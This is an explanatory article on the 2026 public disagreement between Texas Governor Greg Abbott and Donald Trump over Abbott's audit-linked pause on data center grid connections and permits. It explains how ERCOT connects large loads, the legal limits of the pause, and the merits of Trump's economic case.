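# The 2026 disagreement between Greg Abbott and Donald Trump over slowing Texas data centers

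## The dispute in brief, and how Texas connects data centers to its grid

In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and President Donald Trump disagreed in public over whether the state should slow the growth of data centers, the large computing sites that run artificial intelligence (AI). On August 3 Abbott told state regulators to stop approving data center connections to the main Texas power grid until they had audited every project waiting to connect. On August 7 Punchbowl News, a political news outlet, released an interview in which Trump called the state's resistance to data centers "a mistake", The Texas Tribune reported.

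The two men seldom differ in public. The Dallas Observer, in *Abbott and Trump disagree on data centers*, described them as "tightly aligned" for many years on matters from immigration to election security, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic*, called the rift unusual. Abbott's own record made it more so, because he had spent years courting the industry whose projects he was now holding up. The main dates are these:

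- November 14, 2025: Abbott joined Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, to announce that Google would invest $40 billion in Texas. He called the state "the epicenter of AI development", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas* (2025).
- June 10, 2026: Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure that serves them. He also promised to work with the Legislature on phasing out "outdated tax incentives", in the words of the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026).
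- August 3, 2026: Abbott ordered the audit and the pause in a letter to the heads of the main grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and of the agency that oversees it, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT).
- August 7, 2026: Trump's criticism came out.
- November 3, 2026: Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on new data centers.
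- Early December 2026: The audit was still open. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reported that ERCOT aimed to publish its findings on December 10 and that regulators planned to discuss them a week later. What had ended, by November 16, was a separate freeze on environmental permits that Abbott had ordered in September. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027.

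### What a data center is, and why it needs so much power

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. An AI data center differs from others in its specialized chips, mostly graphics processors, which perform the vast numbers of multiplications needed to train an AI model or answer a user's question. One top-end chip can draw a kilowatt or more, about as much as a microwave oven, and may run at that level for days. A large site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and engineers pack them closely because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, which takes longer over greater distances.

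Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before it damages the equipment. Some sites blow cooled air over the machines. Others evaporate water, which generally takes less electricity but uses up the water. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid past the chips and lose little of it. The choice affects the power bill and the local water supply. In his August 3 letter, Abbott (2026) told regulators to find out which cooling technology each project would use.

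The size of a data center or a grid is given in megawatts or gigawatts, which measure power, the rate at which electricity is used at a given moment. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Peak demand is the most power that a grid's customers draw at one time. Grid planners care about it more than the yearly total because there must be enough lines and power plants to meet demand in the highest hour of the year. ERCOT's record is 85,508 megawatts, or about 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

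### Why developers chose Texas

Developers first came to Texas for its natural gas and renewable power, existing energy infrastructure, land and business-friendly state government, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*. The state added a financial incentive in 2015, when Abbott signed House Bill 2712. According to Mesa, the law gave qualifying large data centers a 20-year exemption from sales and use tax on eligible purchases. The exemption is valuable because data centers buy large amounts of computing equipment and replace it every few years.

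Abbott kept promoting the state for another decade. Cal Jillson, a political scientist, said in FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* that the governor had "worked very hard" to put Texas at the center of the buildout. The high point was Google's November 2025 announcement of three new campuses, one in Armstrong County in the Panhandle and two in Haskell County in West Texas. Google planned to pair one of the Haskell sites with a new solar and battery plant, according to KRGV's *Google to build three new data centers in Texas*. The spending was to run through 2027 and was the company's largest investment in any state, Fox Business reported in *Google to invest $40B in Texas data centers in major AI push*. Four days after the announcement, at a business summit in San Antonio, Abbott listed "no state income tax" among the state's attractions,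 according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Highlights Texas’ Economy Of The Future At TAB Summit* (2025).

By 2026 Texas had more data centers in operation than any state except Virginia, according to a Pew Research Center study that Bickerton (2026) cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Lichtenberg reported that in August Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put planned capacity in Texas at roughly 100 gigawatts, more than in Virginia and Utah combined. Lichtenberg also reported that Virginia led in operating capacity, with 17 gigawatts. Announcements of new projects in Texas continued after Abbott's June directive. Later that month Microsoft said it would build a 2-gigawatt data center in Pecos, in West Texas, and pay for all of its energy infrastructure, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

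### ERCOT, PUCT and TCEQ

ERCOT is a nonprofit that runs the power grid serving most of the state. Its control room balances supply and demand from minute to minute, and its planners work out whether the grid can carry new power plants and new customers. It also operates the wholesale market in which generators sell electricity. Utilities, not ERCOT, own the lines. ERCOT calls the utilities that own the high-voltage part of the network transmission service providers.

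PUCT, the state agency that regulates the utilities and oversees ERCOT, has the final word on ERCOT's rules for connecting large customers. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) has no part in running the grid, but a data center usually needs a permit from it. TCEQ issues stormwater permits for construction sites and the air pollution permits that gas-fired power plants require. The governor picks the chairs of both agencies and nominates their commissioners, subject to confirmation by the state Senate, so a letter from the governor carries more weight with either agency than an outsider's request would.

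The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would have a larger role elsewhere in the mainland United States. Most of the country is on one of two large grids, one in the east and one in the west, and power flows freely across state lines within each. ERCOT's grid lies within Texas, and its few links to neighboring grids can carry only a little over one gigawatt. The separation is partly deliberate. In 1935 Congress gave FERC's predecessor authority over the interstate transmission and wholesale sale of electricity, and Texas utilities kept their lines inside the state to avoid federal regulation. FERC still has no authority over most rates and market rules in ERCOT, although national reliability standards do apply there. Some parts of Texas, including El Paso, are outside ERCOT.

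On June 18, 2026, FERC found most grid operators' rules for connecting large customers inadequate and directed them to write new ones, Utility Dive reported. PUCT approved Texas's own new rules the same day.

### How a 500-megawatt project gets its power

A hypothetical developer has an option to buy ranchland in a rural county in ERCOT's territory and wants to run a 500-megawatt data center on it. At full power, the data center would draw about 0.6 percent of ERCOT's record peak demand. Running at that level all year, it would use around 4.4 million megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 300,000 Texas homes.

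ERCOT classifies any site with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more as a large load, and new large loads must go through a special connection process. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the steps as of December 2025. Regulators have since changed the study stage more than any other.

The developer first sends an interconnection request to the local transmission service provider, not to ERCOT. The request states the site's peak demand, the date it should start drawing power, and a schedule for reaching full demand, such as 100 megawatts in the first year, 300 in the second and 500 in the third. The provider charges a fee and notifies ERCOT, which gives the project an identification number. The provider and ERCOT then hold a kickoff meeting to decide what to study. The developer may attend, except during discussion of confidential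 matters or critical infrastructure.

A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, added a test at this point of whether a developer is serious. It told PUCT to set standards for large customers, including a study fee of at least $100,000. Under PUCT's 2026 draft, a developer would also have to sign an intermediate agreement before any study began and show control of the land through a deed, a lease or a purchase option, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings. The option on the ranch would meet the land requirement.

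Engineers then study the request by adding the 500 megawatts to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line overloads, both on an ordinary day and after the sudden loss of a line or a power plant, whether the voltage stays stable, and whether protective equipment would still clear a short circuit. The results show how much of the 500 megawatts the grid can reliably serve by the date the developer asked for, and what new equipment the rest would need. If the upgrades take until the third year, the schedule in the request has to change.

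Utilities used to study each project separately, and ERCOT reviewed each study. Many requests are for a gigawatt or more, so if another developer nearby signed an agreement while a study was under way, the results could change and the engineers might have to start again. Batch Zero, which PUCT approved on June 18, 2026, is ERCOT's first attempt to study many requests together. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes it as "transitional" and as a study of reliability "on a system-wide basis", open to projects that meet criteria for maturity and commitment. The July edition of ERCOT's planning guide (2026) separates projects that count as settled and need no additional study from those that go into the batch for study and allocation.

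Suppose the ranch project falls into the group that still needs study. ERCOT planned to tell applicants in August 2026 whether they were in the batch, and to publish a final transmission plan for it in fall 2027. A developer who was left out would wait for Batch 1, with applications due to open in summer 2027. Customers who let ERCOT cut their power when the local grid is under strain have another route.

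Finishing the study does not entitle the developer to any electricity. Under the December 2025 rules, the developer then had 180 days to sign the connection agreement, give the utility notice to proceed with construction, and put up financial security. The security works as a deposit that covers the utility's costs if the data center never opens or is smaller than promised. PUCT's draft added a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, as Mondaq reported, which would be $25 million for this project. The commission reduced the non-refundable fees when it approved Batch Zero, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*, so $25 million is best read as an upper figure. Under the draft, the developer would get all of the remaining security back only after running at the contracted peak for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission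 of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

Once the agreement is signed and the utility has received the security, the utility starts building the lines and substations while the developer puts up the buildings. When the site is ready, the utility asks ERCOT for approval to energize it, or switch it on. ERCOT first checks that the site appears in the model its control room uses, that the meters send accurate readings, and that the connection will not destabilize the grid.

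It also looks at how the data center responds to a brief voltage dip. Sites full of power electronics tend to disconnect themselves, and if several large ones do so together, the grid suddenly has far more supply than demand. In August 2026, Texas regulators approved standards for "ride-through", which means staying connected during the dip. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, from E&E News, quotes an industry representative's estimate that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate the ranch project would pay $250 million to $500 million, far more than the proposed connection fee, though the estimate comes from the companies that have to pay.

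A site's approval to energize may cover only its first 100 megawatts. If the rest depends on grid upgrades, the utility must report each upgrade as it enters service and get ERCOT's written consent before the site draws more power.

A developer can avoid nearly all of this by building a power plant on the ranch and never connecting to the grid. Utility Dive reported that such a site would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though it might still have to register with PUCT. A gas plant would also need an air permit from TCEQ.

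## What Abbott's pause stopped and what it did not

The August 3 order stopped approvals to connect to the grid until the audit was over. Developers could still buy land, hire engineers and, in many cases, start building. Reporters and lawyers called this a pause, a halt or a moratorium, terms that differ in how formal a stop they describe and what ends it.

### Pause, moratorium, ban and audit

A pause is any temporary stop, formal or informal. A moratorium is a formal halt to approvals, either for a set time or until a stated event, such as a law passing. A ban has no planned end. An audit checks facts, and a project can move ahead while regulators conduct it.

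Less than a month before Abbott's letter, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order creating the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). In Texas, Hill County was apparently the first county to pass a moratorium, but it replaced the measure in June 2026 with a checklist of requirements for developers, according to Goldenstein's *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (2026).

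Abbott used only one of these words, "audit", in his letter. He told PUCT's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, and ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". One reason he gave was that some data centers had failed to comply with a PUCT survey of their water and power use. He set no end date or minimum length for the audit.

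Two sentences in the letter also set different tests for refusing a connection. One requires regulators to deny any project that fails to meet the requirements of PUCT, ERCOT and state law, and the other requires them to deny any project that fails to comply with the audit itself. A developer who ignored the audit's questions would plainly fail. It is much less clear what would happen to a developer who answered them all and reported, say, heavy use of a town's water supply.

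Abbott's press office described his order more broadly than his letter did. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), regulators had to finish the audit "before any data center project moves forward". Read literally, that would stop work on a half-built site. The letter restricts only approvals, and Abbott sent it to the officials who grant them, not to developers, utilities or builders.

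Law firms disagreed about what to call the order. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) wrote of a "regulatory moratorium", while Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) advised clients that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development". Within ERCOT's process, the order worked much like a moratorium because approvals stopped until the end of the audit. But it did not stop development as a whole, and it was a letter from Abbott, who does not grant the approvals, so "pause" is the better word. "Ban" is wrong because Abbott expected projects that passed to connect.

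### What stopped at ERCOT

The order came four days before August 7, when ERCOT was due to announce how it had classified the large loads that had applied for Batch Zero. ERCOT postponed the announcement and suspended the study.

According to Gibson Dunn, ERCOT had already planned to check Batch Zero applicants' statements after classifying their projects and before delivering the study results in April 2027. Abbott's order required the checks before classification. It also added questions that have little to do with whether a power line can carry the load, such as who owns the project and how it will limit noise.

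During the pause, ERCOT kept reviewing the computer models that developers had submitted, though it needed more time. It did not ask to move the April 9, 2027 deadline for the study results, but said it might have to later. The long-term forecast of electricity demand, which influences what power lines the state builds, slipped from its mid-August date because ERCOT wanted to include the classified projects.

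The order held up fewer projects than the first headlines suggested. More than 1,800 were in ERCOT's queue, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). Later in August, ERCOT told PUCT that between 250 and 300 would go through the audit, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'*. Many of the others were probably too far from approval to lose much by the delay, since they would have had to wait for a later batch anyway.

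A delay of a few months also hurts some developers more than others. In *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026), Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, said that the larger projects in Batch Zero were well financed and might be able to withstand the delay. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, said that smaller developers could not afford to keep their financing in place that long. One of his clients had already asked whether it was too late to drop out and recover a fee of $50,000 per megawatt. Under the draft rules at the time, a developer that withdrew would first pay the utility's costs and then get back only 20 percent of what remained of its per-megawatt security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

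### Whether the letter bound anyone

K&L Gates' *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (2026), a client alert from the day after the letter, concluded that a Texas governor has no direct power to stop a grid connection. PUCT gets its powers from the Texas Utilities Code, and nothing in that arrangement lets the governor freeze the queue or reject a project.

Abbott's letter did not release ERCOT from the August 7 deadline in its planning rules. The pause needed legal approval from PUCT, so on August 10 ERCOT asked the commission for a "good cause" exception, which is permission to depart from a rule for a stated reason.

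The governor appoints PUCT's commissioners to staggered six-year terms, and Abbott had appointed all five. Under the Texas Constitution he could remove one only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but K&L Gates noted that he could press any of them to resign. The firm concluded that the pause was "enforceable in practice", whatever its legal standing.

Companies can yield to this kind of pressure before any regulator acts. In July 2026 the developer Diode dropped a planned data center near Cedar Creek Lake, in Henderson County. It told county officials that the project did not meet the governor's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). The governor's office had an interest in taking credit, and local opposition may have mattered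 more than the governor's directives.

The agencies may not have had the authority to do everything Abbott asked. K&L Gates thought that an audit tied to screening connection requests would probably fit within Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law on large power users. A broad halt was harder to defend. In his June letter, Abbott himself had asked the two agencies to list the "statutory limitations" on their powers (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). In his July 17 reply, which a developer who lost a connection could cite against the commission, Gleeson wrote that PUCT had not historically regulated electricity customers and would need new powers from the Legislature to do so.

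The lack of a clear standard for approval would also help such a developer. Abbott listed what regulators should collect but never said what answers would be acceptable. K&L Gates warned that two similar projects might get opposite results with no explanation, and that a court could more easily find a refusal arbitrary if the agency had published no criteria. ERCOT's plan later made the test somewhat clearer. According to Gibson Dunn, a large load would become ineligible for Batch Zero if it failed to respond or if ERCOT found that it had submitted materially false information. Those conditions don't limit how much water a project can use.

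Most of the firms' advice was practical. K&L Gates told clients to gather ownership charts, tax agreements and water plans before anyone asked for them, and to keep the argument about authority in reserve in case a delay ruined a deal. It also thought the audit would probably help well-funded projects by clearing out speculative ones. Troutman Pepper Locke told clients to check whether the pause would trigger contract clauses on changes in law or events beyond a party's control. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) noted that leases and contracts for power, equipment and construction might depend on ERCOT's old timetable. Foley & Lardner told lenders to plan for a delay with no fixed end.

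No developer is publicly known to have challenged the pause in court by early December 2026. Jones Day had advised that the order did not rule out a legal challenge, but a developer's best case would come after a refusal, and ERCOT had not yet published its findings. In the one prominent lawsuit that autumn, PUCT sued the office of the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, to keep records on data centers secret. *PUC sues Paxton’s office over release of data center records* (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026) described the case as a test of whether officials can withhold the sites' locations under the state's Homeland Security Act.

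### Five hard cases

The limits of the order are easier to see with the 500-megawatt ranch project from the previous section, changing one fact at a time.

If the developer had signed a connection agreement with the utility in July, the pause would still have applied, because Abbott made no exception for signed agreements. K&L Gates expected the order to affect every project that was not yet connected. The agreement would have helped the developer defend the project in the audit, but would not have guaranteed approval. It might also have allowed some technical work to continue. ERCOT asked PUCT to let it keep assessing how projects that appeared to need no further study would affect the grid's stability, before formally classifying them. Six large loads were due to be in the August round of these assessments, and up to 17 could join in November. ERCOT said that being in a round did not give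 a project permission to switch on. Jones Day advised that the restrictions did not prevent companies from enforcing rights they already had, so the developer could still have enforced the contract.

The August letter did not tell builders to stop work on half-finished data centers. A developer could keep pouring concrete and installing chips, but risked ending up with a finished data center and no power. Data centers already in operation were not affected by the pause, according to Linklaters, another law firm. For sites that were partly switched on, the letter can be read either way. If ERCOT had approved a site's first 100 megawatts and the developer wanted the next 200, the request was still moving through ERCOT's process, but the site was hardly an "additional" data center.

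The order's wording did not cover a ranch project with its own gas plant and no grid connection, because such a project would not be "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process". TechSpot (2026) reported that projects of this kind were exempt, but Foley & Lardner wrote only that they "may not be subject" to the order, and K&L Gates treated the question as open. TechSpot's reading is the better one on the text alone. A developer who built a gas plant but also wanted a grid connection for backup would be subject to the audit.

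If the ranch were near El Paso, ERCOT would not oversee its grid connection and the pause would not apply. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, including parts of the Panhandle and far East Texas, according to Foley & Lardner. A developer deterred by the delay could in principle look for land there but would need power from a different grid.

The pause also delayed large factories, although Abbott's letter covers only data centers, whether they train AI models or mine cryptocurrency. ERCOT studies all large loads together in Batch Zero, so a factory waiting in the batch did not get its August 7 answer either. Gibson Dunn reported that ERCOT would send its compliance questions to every large load in the batch, and a factory that failed to answer could lose its place.

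### The halt to environmental permits

The exemptions for off-grid and out-of-region projects lasted seven weeks. On September 21 Abbott wrote to Kelly Keel, TCEQ's executive director, and told the agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. The halt was to last until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, had completed their audits, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. Abbott's stated reason was that TCEQ would need to consider the audits' findings when it decided on later applications.

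This order applied much more broadly than the August one. TCEQ's air and stormwater permits cover the whole state, including El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's territory, and they apply to sites that don't connect to the grid. Even diesel backup generators can need an air permit. A developer who had avoided the August order by building a power plant on site could no longer get a new permit for it. But the order's legal basis was no firmer. TCEQ's permitting powers also come from the Legislature, and Abbott's influence over the agency again came from his power of appointment.

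Four weeks later, it emerged that some permits had gone through anyway. On October 19, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has fought data center projects in Texas, named more than a dozen data center plans that it said were still advancing at TCEQ. At least six had received new stormwater permits after Abbott's order, Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, another advocacy group, together counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026) in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*.

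The six stormwater permits are the strongest part of this evidence. On October 20 a TCEQ spokesman said the agency had suspended them, which it could do only if it had issued them. The rest is weaker because both groups were campaigning against the projects, and an "action" on an application need not be an approval. The stormwater permits allowed developers to start moving earth but not to run a gas plant, so they are not evidence that TCEQ was still approving new air pollution.

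TCEQ maintained that it was complying. Its interim executive director wrote to Abbott on October 19 that the agency had paused permits for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers". Abbott had asked for a broader pause, on "all permits related to data center projects". The agency's narrower wording made it debatable whether the pause covered a pipeline or power plant that served both a data center and other customers.

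*TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that on October 21 TCEQ disabled an online system for filing permit applications. The system was automated, and the agency now wanted applications on paper so that its staff could review them, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune story that The Gilmer Mirror republished. This suggests that software had issued the six permits without anyone checking whether the sites were for data centers. It also means that TCEQ had gone a month without changing the system to carry out the governor's order.

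The halt ended on November 13, ten days after Abbott lost the election. His office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect communities, and the agency resumed its normal reviews. This fell short of Abbott's September letter, which had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". ERCOT was not due to report its findings until December 10, and in November it had only the answers from 93 percent of the 465 projects it had asked. The Gilmer Mirror described the notice as concerning ERCOT's work and not the water board's.

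Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign. Kathryn Guerra, who runs the group's campaign on the agency, objected that TCEQ was issuing permits again without sharing the results or explaining how it would use them. Her objection is fair on Abbott's own terms, because he had justified the halt by saying TCEQ needed the results first. TCEQ said in its statement only that it would evaluate applications under applicable state and federal laws.

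### "Could be for one day"

Hinojosa, then a state representative, had attacked the August order within hours. According to Webb, she said that the pause "could be for one day" and that Abbott had taken millions from data center executives while offering restrictions that did not exist. She wanted a halt lasting until the Legislature met.

The charge described the letter accurately. Abbott had tied the pause to an audit with no minimum length and no published standard, so regulators could have asked a few questions, said they were satisfied and resumed approving projects. Her own proposal tied the halt to an event that the governor and his appointees could not bring about just by completing paperwork.

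Abbott's campaign replied that he wanted to lower costs for Texans and make data centers "pay their own way". *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* (Jones, 2026) reports that on August 7, after Trump's criticism, Abbott defended the pause as a response to concerns about the power grid and water. Neither statement addressed how long the pause would last. ERCOT came closer on August 14, when it told PUCT that the checks would take several months but fewer than nine. A week later, it was aiming to finish by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

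Hinojosa turned out to be wrong about the length of the connection pause, since the audit behind it was still open four months later. The permit halt gave some support to her suspicion that Abbott could drop a restriction when it suited him. It lasted less than eight weeks and ended soon after the election, before the findings it was supposed to wait for. The timing does not prove his motive, since ERCOT had told PUCT on November 5 that it had enough answers for its final report. But Abbott's office could end the halt by notifying the agency, without a vote.

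## What Trump and Abbott said, and whether Trump's economic case holds

Hinojosa thought Abbott's pause was too weak. Trump complained that Texas was turning away an industry it should want, and he was criticizing an ally. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that on November 11, 2025, three days before the Google announcement, Trump had given Abbott his "Complete and Total Endorsement" for re-election and promised voters that the governor would never let them down.

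### The exchange from August to November

In a Punchbowl News interview released on August 7, Trump said that Texas "sort of is against data centers". He called this a mistake because other communities wanted them and would get the money. According to The Texas Tribune, he said he was "not taking positions", but then said it was wrong for Texas "to say no" to an industry that "could be bigger than oil". Benzinga's *Trump Says Data Centers Could Be Bigger Than Oil* (2026) quotes him as saying that if he were governor, he would want data centers "so badly" and would cut taxes. *Trump calls Texas’ data center crackdown a ‘mistake’* (Webb, 2026) notes that he did not mention Abbott by name.

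Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied the same day that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had answered the state's requests to report their power and water use, and that growth in demand could endanger the grid. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he said. He did not address Trump's economic argument in the statement.

Abbott also responded to the criticism by showing that companies were cooperating. On August 7, his office listed businesses that had responded to his directives (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). A few days later, Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had all pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use. In a Fox News appearance, Abbott described the "guardrails" he had set up to protect local communities (Fox News, *Gov Abbott DEFENDS data center pause despite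 Trump's criticism*). Axios reported that on Fox News Sunday in mid-August, he repeated the 10 percent figure and said the state needed the missing information to project future power demand.

Trump returned to the subject that week at a White House event with cryptocurrency leaders. He said a mayor or governor offered a data center should "absolutely want it" because the jobs and taxes were "enormous", but he acknowledged that the industry needed "a little public relations help", according to Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*. When they asked Abbott's office about Trump's support for data centers, the office again said that Texans must come first.

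Both men were on the air on Sunday, August 23. Abbott told ABC's *This Week* that developers had "dug their own grave" by starting construction before working with the state or local governments. He said the pause would hold until developers met four conditions: they must not take water from communities that need it or power the grid needs, must lower the cost of electricity for consumers, and must not disturb neighborhoods or rural communities (Key, 2026). ABC titled its video with another of his remarks, "People are not talking to me about Trump" (ABC News, *Gov. Abbott on voter concerns*, 2026).

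That afternoon the New York radio station 77 WABC broadcast an interview of Trump by Michael Cohen, his former lawyer. Trump said that communities that turn down a data center are "making a mistake" because data centers create "tremendous amounts of jobs and money". He also denied that the sites draw on the grid, saying that companies were building power plants for them. Trump was not replying to Abbott, although some coverage presented the two interviews as a direct clash. He had recorded his interview the week before, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"*, and part of it had been online since August 20, according to Roll Call (2026).

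Trump made his strongest statement in a Truth Social post on August 31, nine weeks before the midterm elections. Addressing communities across the country, he wrote that the only reason not to want data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor". Those that wanted to be rich, "with far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", should "let Data Reign". He warned against killing "the Golden Goose" and wrote that China "could not be happier" with the opposition, according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026).

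On election day, November 3, Trump praised Abbott as "strong and highly respected". That night, after Abbott lost, Trump wrote that the governor had become a "RINO", a Republican in name only (Runnels, 2026, *Greg Abbott lost because he became a RINO, Trump says*). Trump dated the change to "the last six months of his political life" but did not say which decisions he meant (Rodriguez, 2026, *Trump Criticizes Greg Abbott Following Texas Gubernatorial Loss*). That period includes every step Abbott took against data centers from June onward, but also everything else he did in those months. If Trump did mean data centers, polling weighs against his explanation for the loss. A University of Houston poll in October found that 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limits on how many data centers the state allows (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa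 wins governor’s race*).

### How far they disagreed

Trump and Abbott both said that data centers should "pay their own way". Trump said at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on July 23 that his administration was insisting that they do so, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). Abbott said on August 12 that his rules made them do so, according to the Office of the Texas Governor (2026).

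Trump and Abbott also held similar positions on power. Trump wanted companies to build their own plants, and said that the surplus would go to the grid and bring rates down. Abbott asked for much the same result in the conditions he gave on ABC. When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about the August 31 post, he made an argument that Abbott could have used to defend his pause. Vance said that a data center "should be putting power back into the grid, not taking it out", and that data centers would not be very controversial if they did.

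Trump and Abbott differed mainly over how to treat a company that had not yet shown it would cover its own costs or supply its own power. Trump relied on a voluntary pledge and wanted construction to go ahead, while Abbott held back the grid connection until the company had answered the state's questions. This disagreement about enforcement and timing is fairly large, since a developer has much less reason to cooperate once it is connected.

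Trump's description of Texas as saying "no" was wrong about the August letter, which ordered a review and said projects that passed could proceed. It fits Abbott's remarks from the week before somewhat better. At a July 28 campaign stop in Bullard, East Texas, he said the state "must prohibit" AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. Goldenstein and Guo (2026), in *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for ban on data center development*, noted that this appeared to go further than the regulations he had proposed earlier that month. Most of the planned sites are in rural, unincorporated areas, so such a ban could have stopped many of them, depending on how the state defined a neighborhood. Abbott's order a few days later did not include the ban.

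### Trump's case as an argument

Trump never set out his reasoning in one place. His statements between August 7 and August 31 amount to five premises:

1. Data centers bring a community many jobs and a lot of money.
2. A place that refuses them loses them to places that want them.
3. For Texas, the industry could be bigger than oil.
4. Refusing data centers helps China.
5. Data centers build their own power plants, so they do not take electricity from anyone else.

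Trump concluded that Texas was making a mistake. His argument is against refusing data centers. To argue against a pause of several months, he would also have to show that the delay itself would drive projects away or cost Texas more than the audit was worth.

Jones reported that Matthew Wilson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, thought Trump might "have the right of the argument" on the economy and national security, even though most voters disagreed. The evidence supports some of Trump's premises better than others.

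### Jobs

Building a data center takes a large workforce. In August, the technology investor Gavin Baker published a six-part case for data centers, which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted. It stressed demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and contractors, according to *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026). This demand for workers has made building-trade unions some of the industry's most important allies.

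Most of those jobs end when the site opens. Data centers then run with a small staff, and the construction firms are often not local, according to The Next Web's *Trump says refusing a data centre is a mistake. Abbott disagrees*. Axios reported that data centers provide fewer permanent jobs than the warehouses and factories that usually receive tax incentives.

Google plans to spend $40 billion on three Texas campuses. Even if each had 1,000 permanent staff, which would be high for a data center, Google would spend more than $13 million per permanent job. A car factory usually costs a small fraction of that per worker.

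Defenders of the industry can fairly answer that construction work continues for years. Developers build large campuses in phases over several years and replace the chips every few years, so a region with many sites can keep its electricians busy for a decade. On this view, a long halt would interrupt a steady flow of work. But as workers move from site to site, the town with the first site may not see much of their wages after they leave. Trump's word "enormous" is reasonable for construction jobs but wrong for permanent ones.

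### Local revenue

Trump's case is stronger on tax revenue. Texas counties rely heavily on property tax, and a data center is extremely valuable property that adds no children to local schools and little traffic after construction.

Suppose the appraiser values the buildings and equipment of the hypothetical 500-megawatt ranch project at $10 billion, and the county taxes property at 40 cents per $100 of value. The county would collect $40 million a year in property tax, more than many rural Texas counties spend.

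Developers usually ask first for an abatement, in which the county waives part or all of the tax on new property. Texas law allows this for up to ten years. With an 80 percent abatement, the ranch project would pay the county $8 million a year, which might still make it the county's largest taxpayer.

The county's income is less certain in the later years because computing equipment loses value quickly. The original chips may be worth very little by the time the abatement ends, so the county's income will depend on whether the owner has replaced them. School districts cannot grant abatements under the same law, and they typically tax at a higher rate than counties. But the state's school funding formula offsets much of their gain by reducing state aid or taking back part of the extra revenue.

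Data centers in other states have generated tax revenue, but they have also received large tax exemptions. In Quincy, Washington, they account for more than half of the local property-tax base, an example Baker used and Basu reported. Meta says tax revenue from its Louisiana campus has paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, though the company also received $3.3 billion in tax exemptions for the site, according to The Next Web. Ohio expected its data center exemptions to cost $136 million, but its governor, Mike DeWine, now puts the figure at $1.6 billion.

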